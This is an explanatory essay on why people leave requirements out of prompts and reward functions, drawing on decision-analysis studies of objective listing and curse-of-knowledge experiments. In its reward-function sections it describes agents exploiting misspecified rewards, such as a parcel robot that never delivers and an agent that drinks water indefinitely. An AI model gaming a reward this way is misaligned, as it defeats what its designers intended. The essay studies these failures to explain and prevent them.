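# Why people writing prompts and reward functions leave out what they care about

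## What a prompt and a reward function have to say

People who want an AI system to do something have to state what they want in a form the system can use. For a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write and follow instructions, that form is a prompt, which gives instructions in ordinary language. For an agent that learns by trial and error, it is a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does. People who write either one regularly leave out things they care about, and how those things are handled then depends on the system. Decision analysts, psychologists, software engineers and machine-learning researchers have each studied parts of this problem.

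### Prompts

The simplest prompt is a one-off request in a chat window. The person reads the answer and asks again if something is wrong. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Prompts Don't Say* that omissions therefore do ordinary users fairly little harm, since they need only one satisfactory answer in the conversation.

A system prompt, the standing text that a company or developer puts in front of every conversation in a product, is harder to get right. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls the people who write such text operators and the people who type into the conversation users. The operator often isn't watching the conversation, so the prompt has to work for requests its writer will never see. Yang and colleagues give the example of a travel adviser whose prompt covers the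 task and the friendly tone but contains nothing about visas. Mentioning visas is a conditional requirement, one that applies only in some situations (here, trips abroad). A developer who tests the adviser only on domestic trips won't see this failure.

Programmers also use instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which sit in a software project's folder. A coding agent, meaning a model that edits and runs code largely by itself, loads the file at the start of a session so that the developer doesn't have to repeat the same rules every time. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 projects. The median length ranged from about 336 to 535 words depending on the tool, and developers kept making small additions. Writing something in such a file does not guarantee that the model receives it. According to *Harness Engineering*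 (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, OpenAI's Codex joins all the files from the project's top folder down to the current one, whereas Mistral Vibe and OpenCode load a subfolder's file only once the agent reads something in that subfolder.

### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a number, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. At each step t the agent is in some state (where it is, what it is carrying) and takes an action. The reward function turns that into a number, r_t. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Training looks for the policy with the largest return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards counting for less:

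G = Σ γ^t r_t = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

When outcomes depend partly on chance, training aims to maximize the average return. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run has no fixed end, and it sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that this horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is roughly ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99.

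Suppose a designer wants a robot to bring a parcel to a door. Delivery earns 5 points and ends the run. To help learning along, the designer adds 2 points for every step the robot spends with the parcel on board, and sets γ at 0.9. A robot that carries the parcel for two steps and delivers it on the third collects 2, 2 and 5:

G = 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 5 = 7.85

A robot that just drives around with the parcel collects 2, 2 and 2 in the same three steps, for a return of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. This is less than the return for delivering, as the designer wanted. But the robot can keep driving. After five steps its return is 8.19, which is more than the return for delivering, and if nothing ever stops it the total approaches 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The best policy under this reward function is therefore never to deliver. The designer correctly gave delivering a higher reward than carrying, but still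 got the task wrong because the agent maximizes the sum of rewards.

Some researchers hold that everything we mean by goals comes down to maximizing an expected sum of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, quotes this "reward hypothesis" and adds that its truth depends on what one means by goals. Even if the hypothesis holds, somebody still has to choose the right rewards, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says that the design of the reward function directly determines which policy the agent learns.

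A language model has defaults for filling gaps in a prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, tells them to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. A reward function has no such defaults. If the parcel robot's shortest route runs through a flower bed and no term in its reward function covers flower beds, they have zero weight in its choice of route.

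### Requirements, omissions and underspecification

A requirement is something the writer wants the system's output or behaviour to satisfy, whether or not they write it down. An omission is a requirement the writer did not state but would endorse on seeing it. An instruction is underspecified when it lacks essential requirements, so that, as Yang and colleagues write, "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible".

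OpenAI uses the request "Clean up my desktop" to illustrate a misunderstood task. An assistant could delete every file, move everything into a single folder called Old, or sort the files by project. Each of these leaves a clean desktop, but the user can't have wanted all three. Adding "keep everything" rules out only the deletion. The instruction is underspecified even if the assistant happens to pick the version the user had in mind, because the term describes the text rather than the outcome.

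Underspecification is closely related to ambiguity, and papers distinguish the two differently. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines ambiguity as a word or sentence having two meanings, and underspecification as a request and its context together providing too little information to determine what the agent should do. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), an underspecified request states its problem clearly but omits facts needed to solve it. That paper also gives the best reason to distinguish them. A reader can find the competing meanings of an ambiguous phrase in the text, but nothing in the text shows that a requirement is missing.

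A developer who runs a model several times and looks for disagreement can still miss details that the prompt leaves out. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this by sampling ten programs per task from coding models whose task descriptions lacked details. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model and the version of the exercises.

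### Five reasons a requirement goes missing

The following list groups cases from fields that use different vocabularies. It does not come from any single study, and some cases fit more than one category.

1. *It did not come to mind.* The writer holds the preference and would recognize it at once, but did not think of it while writing. Askell and colleagues have a name for some of these, "background desiderata": implicit standards that a user might not mention even when asked about final goals. Their example is a programmer who wants the code to stay in the language it is already in.

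2. *The writer assumed it was understood.* Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and may get an itinerary with an extremely long layover. Nobody wants that, which is exactly why the traveller did not think it needed saying. Developers do the same thing on a larger scale. Yang and colleagues observe that they write prompts in the expectation that the model will fill gaps with common sense, as a person would.

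3. *The writer meant it but encoded it wrongly.* The parcel robot is a case of this. So is a reward function from a grid-world experiment by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, where an expert wanted the agent to keep itself fed and wrote rewards under which the best policy was to go on drinking water indefinitely.

4. *The writer left it out on purpose*, to save effort or out of trust in the default. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models this as a trade. The user's taste is a number θ, the system knows how tastes are distributed in the population and returns its best guess θ̂, and the user loses (θ̂ − θ)² when the guess is off. Telling the system more shrinks the expected loss but costs time. For someone whose taste sits near the average, silence is a sensible choice. Someone with unusual taste pays for it, and pays steeply,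 since the loss grows with the square of the distance.

5. *The writer did not know it until outputs appeared.* A person who asks for "a word that means happy" may find out only on reading "jubilant" that a quieter word was wanted. No amount of care beforehand would have produced that requirement, because the preference took shape in reaction to something concrete. Much prompt writing proceeds in this way: developers start with a short prompt, look at what comes back, and add instructions when they dislike it.

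In a wrong encoding, the writer did state something, but it does not mean what the writer thinks it means, so it is not strictly an omission. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the system does something unwelcome that its instructions permit. One can also redescribe almost any wrong encoding as an omission ("the designer forgot to add that carrying the parcel has to lead somewhere"). They differ in how the writer would react to a reminder. If asked whether delivery matters, the parcel robot's designer would say that the reward already covers it, with 5 points. A checklist can therefore catch a forgotten requirement, but it will miss one that the writer believes is already in place. Catching that requires calculating what the rewards add up to or watching what the agent does.

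### The measuring problem

To count what a prompt leaves out, a researcher needs a separate record of what the writer wanted, and usually none exists.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had two people label a sample of 332 instruction files by topic, with a third resolving disagreements. Instructions about testing appeared in 75.9% of the files, about security in 14.8% and about performance in 14.5%. Nobody can tell from the files alone how many of those without such instructions leave out something the writer cared about, or which of the five reasons explains each omission. A small library may need no security instructions, and a maintainer may enforce security by other means or trust the agent's default behavior. The researchers interpret the low figures as a significant gap, and they may well be right.

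Studies get around the problem in three main ways. In one, people write down what they want, then go through a prepared list and mark what they left out, as students did in experiments on personal decisions. This method comes closest to the definition of an omission, because the writers themselves endorse the missing items. But they may mark an item because it sounds reasonable, rather than because its absence would have mattered to them.

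Another is a known task metric. The experimenter defines success and checks whether the participant's reward function leads to it. In Booth and colleagues' grid world, for example, the metric is the number of time steps a simulated creature goes without hunger. Such a metric gives a clear answer, but only for tasks where somebody can write it down, which Booth and colleagues concede is often a challenging problem in itself.

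For prompts, researchers usually use expert annotation. People with relevant background decide which requirements matter for a task, and the researchers then check prompts or outputs against that selection. Yang and colleagues used three annotators per task and kept any requirement that at least one of them selected. They noted that annotators may disagree, which they consider natural because a task has no fixed set of requirements. The resulting list therefore contains what some knowledgeable person would want, which may not be what the person who wrote a given prompt wanted.

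Researchers can also build the record into the experiment. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) starts with complete requests to research agents, systems that search for sources and write up an answer, and then removes or blurs details. For a large proportion of requests, losing one key detail lowered the score for covering what the full request asked for. Removing a user's preferences lowered the score less, often by too little to be statistically significant. The experimenter knows exactly what is missing because they chose the omissions, but people writing their own requests may leave out different things.

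Ellis and Huang tested prompts against people's own later choices. Their 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and then made 13 further choices themselves. An agent working from the prompt matched 71% of those later choices, while one working from the first 13 choices matched 74%. Two of those first choices were enough to equal the prompt. The difference is small, and for about a quarter of the participants the prompt did better. Prompts written by an AI facing the same lotteries did about as well as the full choice data, so informative wording was available and the participants had trouble finding it. They also had trouble telling which agent was better. When they had to pick one of the two to act for them, the share who picked the better one was not significantly above half.

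## Students listing what they want from a decision

People have to think of a requirement before they can put it in a prompt. In *Generating Objectives*, a decision analysis study, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list their objectives, meaning everything they wanted to achieve by making a particular decision. The students wrote for themselves, so the study tested this step without also requiring them to judge what a reader would understand.

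All three studies in the paper followed the same steps:

1. The student lists every objective relevant to the decision, without help.
2. The student reads a master list of about 30 possible objectives, which the researchers compiled, and ticks those that apply.
3. The student compares the two lists and marks each ticked item that corresponds to something on the first page. One entry may match several items.
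4. The student ranks or rates the ticked items by importance.

If a ticked item matches something the student wrote, it is a self-generated objective. Otherwise, it is a recognized objective, one that the student endorses but did not think of. Suppose a student choosing a business school writes only "location", then ticks "geographic location", "availability of electives" and "personal growth potential". That student has one self-generated objective and two recognized ones.

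### Two school choices and an internship

The first study asked MBA students, all of whom had already chosen a school, to imagine that they had not. Sixty-two students filled in the forms correctly. On average, they listed 7.4 objectives themselves and ticked 13.6 of the 28 on the master list. Of the ticked objectives, 6.0 matched their own lists and 7.6 were ones they had left out. The students then ranked their ten most important objectives, and on average they had left out four of them. 71% of students had left out at least one of their top five, and 10% had left out the objective they ranked first.

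People might rank their own ideas higher out of pride, or rank the missed ones higher because they had just noticed how many there were. The second study therefore had 70 executive MBA students pick their top ten straight away but rank them by email a week later, when they would find it harder to remember which had been their own. On average, they had missed 7.7 of the 14.3 objectives they ticked. This time 79% had missed one of their top five, and 35% had missed the one they ranked first.

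The third study used a decision that was still open. Twenty-eight first-year students who were looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives. The researchers encouraged them to consult other people and sent a reminder halfway through. Even so, of the 14.8 objectives the students ticked on average, 7.9 were ones they had not listed themselves. They rated the importance of these at 6.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed. The difference is statistically reliable but small.

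Keeney had already seen something similar as a consultant. In 1995 he interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, a company that the disc-drive maker Seagate Technology was assembling from about a dozen firms it had bought. He spent about an hour with each, asking about customers, shareholders, society and their own ambitions, then sent each executive a list of their objectives to correct. The merged list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%. Only seven of the 12 had mentioned significant profits.

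Bond and colleagues go a little far in treating the other 64% as objectives the executives later recognized. The executives agreed as a group that the merged list represented what the company wanted, but they did not tick items one by one, and a list merged from 12 people will almost always be longer than any one person's. The case is better evidence that even a long, guided interview with one well-informed person leaves out much of what colleagues would add.

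### Low effort, suggestion and generous matching

The students may not have tried very hard. If so, those who listed the fewest objectives should have recognized the most, but in the first study Bond and colleagues found a slightly positive correlation (r = 0.18) that was not statistically significant. This is a weak test because someone who cares about many things will tend both to list more and to tick more, which pushes the correlation up and can hide the effect of rushing. The internship study is better evidence against time pressure, since those students had a week.

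A second worry is that people tick whatever sounds sensible. To check this, the researchers waited about five days, then asked the internship students to rate the objectives they had ticked, along with two items added to each student's list. One, "allows me to mentor other employees", was not on the master list, and no student had mentioned it. It received an average rating of 2.9. The other, about improving communication skills, was on the master list, but only five students had ticked it. It received 4.7. The recognized objectives averaged 6.8, so the students were not approving everything put in front of them. The check can't distinguish objectives a student had wanted all along from those they began to want on reading the list, because both would be rated highly five days later.

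The matching step also makes the number of omissions uncertain. Some students matched items loosely. One matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to "helps me make good networking contacts". Bond and colleagues accepted all such matches, so stricter matching would have raised the number of omissions. But the number also depends on how finely the master list divides objectives. The internship list had separate items for enhancing one's resume, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a respected company. A student who wrote "helps my career" and matched it to only one of these would seem to have missed the other two. The researchers also did not separate ends from means, so some missed items may only be ways of achieving something the student had already written down.

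One half is therefore a rough figure. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions.

### Thinking too narrowly or not deeply enough

Two years later, the same researchers looked for causes and remedies in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010). They first had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, tick the relevant ones on a list of 36, and explain why they had missed some. Of the 78 usable explanations, 49% described thinking that was too narrow. One student "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". Another 36% described thinking that was too shallow, meaning they had not given the question enough thought.

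People are not always good at explaining their own lapses, so the researchers also went back to the 2008 data. They sorted each master list into four categories. For internships, these were tangible benefits, professional skills, later job offers and psychological benefits. If categories play no part in how people come up with objectives, a student who listed 40% of the ticked items overall should have listed about 40% of those in each category:

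expected number in a category = ticked items in that category × (all self-generated objectives ÷ all ticked items)

For each student, the researchers then ranked the categories by how many objectives the student had come up with unaided. In the first study, the top category averaged 2.60 of these objectives, compared with an expected 1.84, and the bottom category averaged 0.58, compared with an expected 1.36. Bond and colleagues concluded that students dwell on one kind of objective and have trouble switching to another.

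This comparison is flawed because the researchers picked out the fullest category after seeing the counts, and the fullest of four categories will usually exceed its fair share by luck alone. If a student ticked 16 items, four in each category, and had listed six of them at random, the average category would hold 1.5 of the six. But the fullest would hold about 2.5 on average and the emptiest about 0.6, which is very close to what the researchers observed. The reanalysis therefore adds little to the students' own explanations. Experiments that change how people go about the task are more informative.

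### Sample objectives, category names and a warning

In the first of three experiments, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then saw five headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating", and added another 4.5. Some of the additions repeated earlier entries or matched nothing on the master list, but they still raised the number of self-generated objectives by about 30%. The students ticked 21.9 objectives on the master list on average, about nine of which they had failed to list themselves. Because every student received both the headings and a second attempt, the experiment could not separate their effects.

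The second experiment gave 158 MBA students only one attempt to list their objectives for choosing a school. Each student received one of three forms. One had blank lines, another had blank lines under five headings, and the third began with four sample objectives. Students with headings listed more objectives on average than students with only blank lines (12.7 against 9.2), but both groups missed an average of 7.9 items on the master list. The headings apparently led students to write in more detail about concerns they would have covered anyway.

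The samples made the students' lists less complete, and those who saw them missed 10.8 objectives. Psychologists call this part-list cueing, where seeing some members of a set can make it harder to recall the rest. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or rankings, which may have kept the students' attention on those topics.

In the third experiment, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship, averaging 6.39 each, and then tried again with one of six instructions. The simplest only asked them to review the list and add anything they had missed. The other five began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their important objectives at first, that the missing ones matter just as much as the ones they list, and that most people can find more with more thought.

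| Instruction for the second attempt | Average number added | Students who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category names | 3.56 | 81.4% |

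The warning worked mainly by getting people to resume listing. Four out of five students who only reviewed their lists added nothing, but those who did add something averaged 2.75 new objectives, compared with 3.16 among students who added something after the plain warning. Most people seem to stop because they believe the list is complete, even though they could still find more. This qualifies the 2008 paper's claim that lack of effort was not the cause. The students had probably not been careless, but they could get further once they had a reason to try.

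Higher targets produced more objectives, although students who were asked for at least nine added fewer than five on average. Students rated their added objectives about as highly as their original ones, with averages of 7.23 and 7.28. Every target came with the warning, so the experiment does not show the effect of a target alone. Giving students category names as well as the warning did not reliably work better than the warning alone.

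Bond and colleagues judged this last experiment by how many objectives people added. In the second experiment, headings had made the lists longer without reducing the number of missing items, so the figures in the table probably overstate how much closer the students came to a complete list.

Category names and the warning still have an advantage over samples. A heading such as "personal costs" directs people to an area they may not have considered and lets them fill it in themselves. Someone who knows nothing about the decision can still give the warning. The researchers advise people to list their objectives alone first, then try to roughly double the number. Categories can help at that stage, and a master list should come last. In a group, everyone should do this before any discussion, because hearing other people's ideas can draw them away from their own.

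### Later tests, with and without language models

Category names helped less outside the university. Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019), in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, ran an online survey with 71 stakeholders in five decisions about wastewater infrastructure in Switzerland. Unaided, participants named 3.3 objectives on average and missed others that they later considered important. Category names and an exercise in taking other people's perspectives didn't help substantially, but a master list raised the average to 12 objectives. Part of that gain may be because ticking a box takes less work than writing an objective. The survey did not test the warning.

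A master list is therefore the best-supported aid, but someone has to write it. Haag and colleagues found that five to nine participants using the aids in the survey were enough to produce the 30 to 38 distinct objectives in each decision. If no such group is available, a language model can draft a list in seconds.

It is less clear how good such a list would be. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, compared lists by GPT-4o Mini, a small and now outdated model, with six sets of objectives that decision analysts had published. Most of the items were reasonable individually, but the lists were incomplete, with a median completeness score of 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, the model's list for evacuating large buildings left out risks to the responders. More detailed instructions barely improved the lists. Keeney, whose work supplied the evacuation case, commented that "both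 lists are better than most individuals could create" but that neither was fit for a careful analysis. A list that falls well short of an expert's could still remind an ordinary person of several objectives, but Simon and Siebert did not test whether it does. They recommend that people brainstorm before they consult the model, so that its suggestions don't anchor them.

Two small studies tested such systems with people. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, InDecision, that asks a person to describe an upcoming decision, generates eight concrete options, and has the person narrow them to three. It then suggests criteria that might explain the selection, and the person can keep, change or delete them. The 11 people who tried it often thought of new criteria while looking at the options, but most had forgotten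 these by the time the tool asked for criteria. This is a practical reason to let people write criteria down at any point. The researchers did not count how many criteria people gained.

In *ChoiceMates* (2023), 12 people chose unfamiliar products, such as climbing shoes, by talking to several chatbot characters who each favoured a different product for different reasons. Participants rated their understanding of their own situation at 6.25 out of 7, compared with 4.25 when they used an ordinary web search, but they did not save significantly more options and criteria. One participant came to see portability as important after a character kept bringing it up. The participant may have recognised something they already cared about, or may have been persuaded to care about it.

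One experiment gives some reason to worry that talking to a model can sway the values people report. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults advised strangers on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with a language model instructed not to recommend anything or argue for particular values, while others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. When they then reported their own values, those who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones. The shift was small to moderate (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and had almost disappeared one task later. Someone who accepts a model's suggested objectives during a conversation may therefore endorse them only temporarily. Asking again a few days later, as Bond and colleagues did with the internship students, would catch at least some of these cases.

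### From a student's list to an instruction

The students left things out while working out what they wanted, before they had to explain it to anyone. A prompt writer faces the same difficulty and can also misjudge what the reader already knows. Careful wording doesn't help with a requirement the writer never thought of, and the review group's results suggest that ordinary rereading doesn't either. Warning prompt writers that their list is probably half finished would take almost no effort. However, these experiments did not test the warning on prompts, and it can't reveal criteria that people form only once they see outputs.

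The proportion of objectives that students missed is unlikely to apply to prompts, because the researchers asked for everything relevant, whereas a prompt writer can reasonably leave out whatever the model does well by default.

A student who forgot to write down "location" will still notice it when visiting the campus, and can take it into account when choosing. An operator who left something out of a prompt can't correct for it this way if they aren't watching the conversation.

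Writing a reward function takes more than a complete list of objectives. The students only had to tick an objective and say how important it was, but a designer also has to choose the numbers, and the parcel robot's designer chose the wrong ones.

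## Experiments on judging what other people know

The business students left objectives out because they did not think of them. People writing instructions can also leave out a requirement they have in mind because it seems too obvious to state. One source of this mistake is the curse of knowledge, the tendency of informed people to overestimate how much of their knowledge others share.

In most experiments on judging what other people know, only some participants receive a piece of information, and they then predict what the others will think or do. They know that the others lack the information, and they often earn money for predicting accurately.

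### Traders who already knew the answer

Economists often assume that a well-informed person can work out what a less-informed person would think. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) tested this with a small market in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. First, 51 students at the Wharton business school read reports on eight real companies and predicted each one's earnings per share for 1980. Two months later, two groups of nine other students read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They then traded assets that paid a dividend equal to the first group's average prediction, so to make money, traders had to ignore the actual earnings.

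The researchers measured how far people failed to do so with an index, w:

w = (informed person's guess − uninformed average prediction) ÷ (actual earnings − uninformed average prediction)

Suppose the first group predicted earnings of $2.00 on average and the company earned $3.00. An informed student who guesses the first group predicted $2.40 has a w of 0.4. Someone who ignores the actual earnings has a w of 0, and someone who assumes everybody knew them has a w of 1. Market prices settled between these two extremes.

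To measure the effect of trading, the researchers had 32 MBA students in Chicago make the same guesses without a market. Each guess within 10% of the right figure earned a dollar. Thirteen of the students also learned the right figure after every guess, but this feedback did not reduce their bias. The traders' guesses after trading were about half as biased as the Chicago students', although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Traders with less biased first guesses made slightly more than their share of the bids, offers and trades, which may have helped to correct the others. The comparison is imperfect because the traders came from a different university and had taken part in market experiments before.

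One of the company reports suggests how the bias could arise. The chemicals firm Diamond Shamrock earned $3.37 a share in 1979, and its report included a remark that an acquisition had reduced that figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose to $3.66. To someone who knows this, the remark looks like a clue any reader would pick up. Camerer and colleagues note that it stands out only because it explains a rise that person already knows about.

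### Paying for an answer that does harm

*Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) found that many people seek out extra information that distorts their predictions of how others will perform. If they knew about the distortion, they could avoid the information or leave the predicting to someone else.

In the first experiment, 14 students had ten minutes to solve a puzzle that required a sudden insight. Another 99, about half of whom had seen the solution, predicted how long a solver would take. The solvers took 422 seconds on average, counting the eight who ran out of time. Predictors who hadn't seen the solution guessed 281 seconds, and those who had guessed 216. Both groups guessed too low, and knowing the solution made the error larger.

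Another 53 students then chose whether to receive the same pay as an informed predictor or an uninformed one. Of these, 62% chose an informed predictor, although informed predictors earned less on average ($1.46 against $1.77). Neither the majority for informed predictors nor the difference in earnings was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The second experiment gave clearer results. Sixty-six students watched clips that alternated between two pictures, identical except for one detail, such as a helicopter's missing shadow. Only 20% of those who had to find the difference themselves succeeded. Students who were not told the answer predicted on average that 30% of their uninformed classmates would find it, while those who were told it predicted 58%. The 13 students who found the difference unaided also showed the bias, predicting 63%.

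For one clip, students could give up a 50-cent bonus to learn the answer. Nineteen of the 66 did, and none of them predicted accurately enough to earn anything. The students who declined earned $1.49 on average. Some of the 19 may just have been curious, although the researchers had promised to reveal every answer at the end.

In a third experiment, 59 students chose in each of six rounds between the earnings of informed and uninformed predictors, and choosing the informed ones cost 10 cents. The share who paid the fee peaked at 37% in the second round and fell to 19% in the last, after the researchers had begun revealing how many people saw the change. The students learned whose predictions to rely on but made none themselves, so the experiment does not show that feedback cures the bias in people who have it.

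### Tapped songs and voicemail

Traders and puzzle predictors only had to judge other people, but participants in Newton's much-retold study, *The rocky road from actions to intentions* (1990), also had to communicate with them. They tapped out the rhythm of popular songs and predicted how often listeners would name the songs. According to The Decision Lab's *Curse of Knowledge*, the tappers predicted a success rate of 50%, but the listeners named 3 of 120 songs (2.5%). A tapper thinking of "Happy Birthday to You" can imagine the melody along with the taps, but the listener hears only the taps.

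Newton's study is an unpublished doctoral dissertation that most people know secondhand. Loewenstein and colleagues cite it through another work, and The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* offers it as a sermon illustration. The usual account also lacks a comparison with people who made predictions without knowing the song. This comparison matters because even predictors who had not seen the solution were too optimistic in the puzzle experiment. Some of the gap between 50% and 2.5% may therefore be ordinary optimism.

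Hinds (1999) studied expertise gained through experience, rather than knowledge of a fact just learned. Participants predicted how long a beginner would need to learn simple mobile phone tasks, such as saving a voicemail message. According to a summary by the training company OpenSesame, greater expertise consistently led to greater underestimation. Experts predicted less accurately than people with intermediate experience. Loewenstein and colleagues infer that the person who knows a product best may be the wrong one to write its manual, though their own experiments suggest that a company might well choose that person anyway.

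*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) cites studies in which neither warning people about the bias nor telling them to focus on the other person's perspective reduced it. Rewards and penalties did not help in accounting decisions either. A warning did help, however, when Bond and colleagues gave it to students listing objectives, probably because the students could search their memories for more objectives. Someone who is told that they overestimate what their readers know still doesn't know which facts the readers are missing.

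### Telling what is easy from what is hard

People can misjudge what an audience knows in two ways. They can be poorly calibrated, meaning their estimates are too high or too low on average, or they can have poor resolution, meaning they can't tell which items others find easy and which they find hard. Suppose 80% of people can answer one question and 20% can answer another. Someone who estimates 90% and 30% is 10 points too high on average but ranks the questions correctly. Someone who estimates 20% and 80% has the right average but would explain the question most people can already answer instead of the one most people can't.

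Tullis and Feder measured both in four experiments with 40 trivia questions. An earlier group of 100 students had answered 44% of the questions correctly on average. In the first experiment, 131 students answered each question, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. They went through all the questions three times, and their own accuracy rose from 43% in the first round to 88% in the third. Their average estimate for others rose from 53% to 57%, so they went from overestimating by 9 points to overestimating by about 12. Resolution, measured as the correlation between a student's estimates and the true percentages, fell from 0.55 to 0.49. Both changes are statistically reliable but modest, considering how much the students had learned.

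The second experiment withheld the correct answers to half the questions. Overestimates grew only for questions whose answers the students saw. Resolution declined slightly for both kinds of question but was better overall when students saw the answers. An unfamiliar answer is a sign that few people will know it. Insight puzzles are different because the solution looks obvious once someone has seen it, so Loewenstein and colleagues caution against applying their results to every kind of problem.

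Tullis and Feder then tried to make people rely less on their own knowledge. In the third experiment, students no longer had to answer a question before estimating how many others could, and their estimates did not get worse over the three rounds. The fourth experiment compared the two procedures with 352 students, who had studied some answers up to three times and had not studied other answers at all. Those who answered first based their estimates more heavily on their own knowledge, and their overestimates grew somewhat more with study. But the two groups were equally good at telling easy questions from hard ones, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.47.

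Tullis and Feder conclude that the main obstacle to good resolution is a lack of useful evidence about what others know. When people stop using their own experience as a guide, they have nothing better to use. This may also explain why instructions to take another person's perspective help so little. Tullis and Feder expect the problem to be harder outside the laboratory, where people can't easily trace what they know to a study session a few minutes earlier.

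### The violin in the red container

Birch and Bloom (2007) told Yale students a story about a girl, Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister Denise then moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one is where the blue one was. Some students read that the violin was now in the red container, others only that it was in another container. All of them estimated the chance that Vicki would look in the red container first. Vicki saw none of this, so knowing where the violin was should not have affected the students' estimates. Those who knew it was in the red container put the chance at 34%, and those who did not know put it at 23%. Repetitions of this well-known experiment have found a considerably smaller effect.

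Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the study seven times with larger groups. The difference went in the same direction in six of the seven experiments, but its combined size was 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original 0.47. In one experiment, people who heard only that Denise had rearranged the containers also gave the red one a fairly high chance (29%), as did people who knew the violin was in a purple one (31%). Neither group had been told that the violin was in the red container, so that knowledge can't explain their estimates.

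Abutto (2023), in *Replication of study ‘The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs’*, found a difference of 3.5 percentage points among American college students, but it was not statistically significant. Pooling this result with the original study and two other replications gave a difference of 4.9 points. That figure may still be too high because it includes the original study, and Abutto had to reconstruct one of the other results from incomplete information.

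The effect in this task is probably real but small. It may be small because the story makes Vicki's point of view easy to reconstruct, since the students know where she put the violin and that she was outside when it was moved. Someone who has seen the solution to a puzzle has no similar information about what another person would try. If this explanation is right, people are fairly good at allowing for an event that someone missed, and worse at judging how difficult something is for a person who lacks their information.

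### When the reader is a language model

The uninformed parties in all these experiments were people. How far the results apply to prompts depends on what information the writer has that the language model lacks.

There is a good case that these findings apply to people writing prompts. Suppose the manager of a bicycle shop writes a system prompt telling a booking assistant, which can see the shop's calendar, to "Offer customers the first free repair slot." The manager knows that the only mechanic who repairs electric bicycles works on Thursdays, and takes "free" to mean free for that kind of repair. The calendar doesn't record this, so the assistant books an electric bicycle for Tuesday. Rereading the prompt won't necessarily help, because the manager reads it with the mechanic's hours in mind, much as the informed traders read the remark about Diamond Shamrock's acquisition. Camerer and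 colleagues note that the curse of knowledge also makes explaining seem less necessary, so the manager may never even consider mentioning Thursdays.

The objection is that a language model, unlike a novice, may well know more than the manager about gears, batteries and consumer law. Camerer and colleagues define the curse for cases where the informed person knows everything the other person knows, and more. Here w has no clear meaning, because the model also lacks local facts, such as the mechanic's hours, and the manager's priorities, such as whether regular customers should get the earliest slots. A manager who assumes the model knows everything they know will be right about most general facts and wrong about most local ones.

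This weakens the objection. The model's general knowledge doesn't include the mechanic's hours, so the prompt fails on the point the manager took for granted. But that general knowledge does change the kind of error to expect. The manager could show poor resolution by spending a paragraph on how electric bicycles differ from ordinary ones and still leaving out the line about Thursdays. This can happen even if the manager's overall estimate of the model's knowledge is about right or too low.

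Judging a model may also be harder than judging a classmate. In the first round of the trivia experiment, students' own success was a useful guide to what their peers would know, because they had similar backgrounds. A writer's experience is a poorer guide to a model. A legal rule that took the writer years to learn may be easy for the model, while something every employee learns on the first morning may be missing from its training data.

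Another difficulty is that most of these experiments concerned facts or problems with a correct answer, whereas many of the things people leave out of prompts are preferences. The tapping study comes closest, because the listener lacked something that was in the tapper's head. Results from trivia questions are weak evidence of how far people overestimate how obvious their own wishes are to others.

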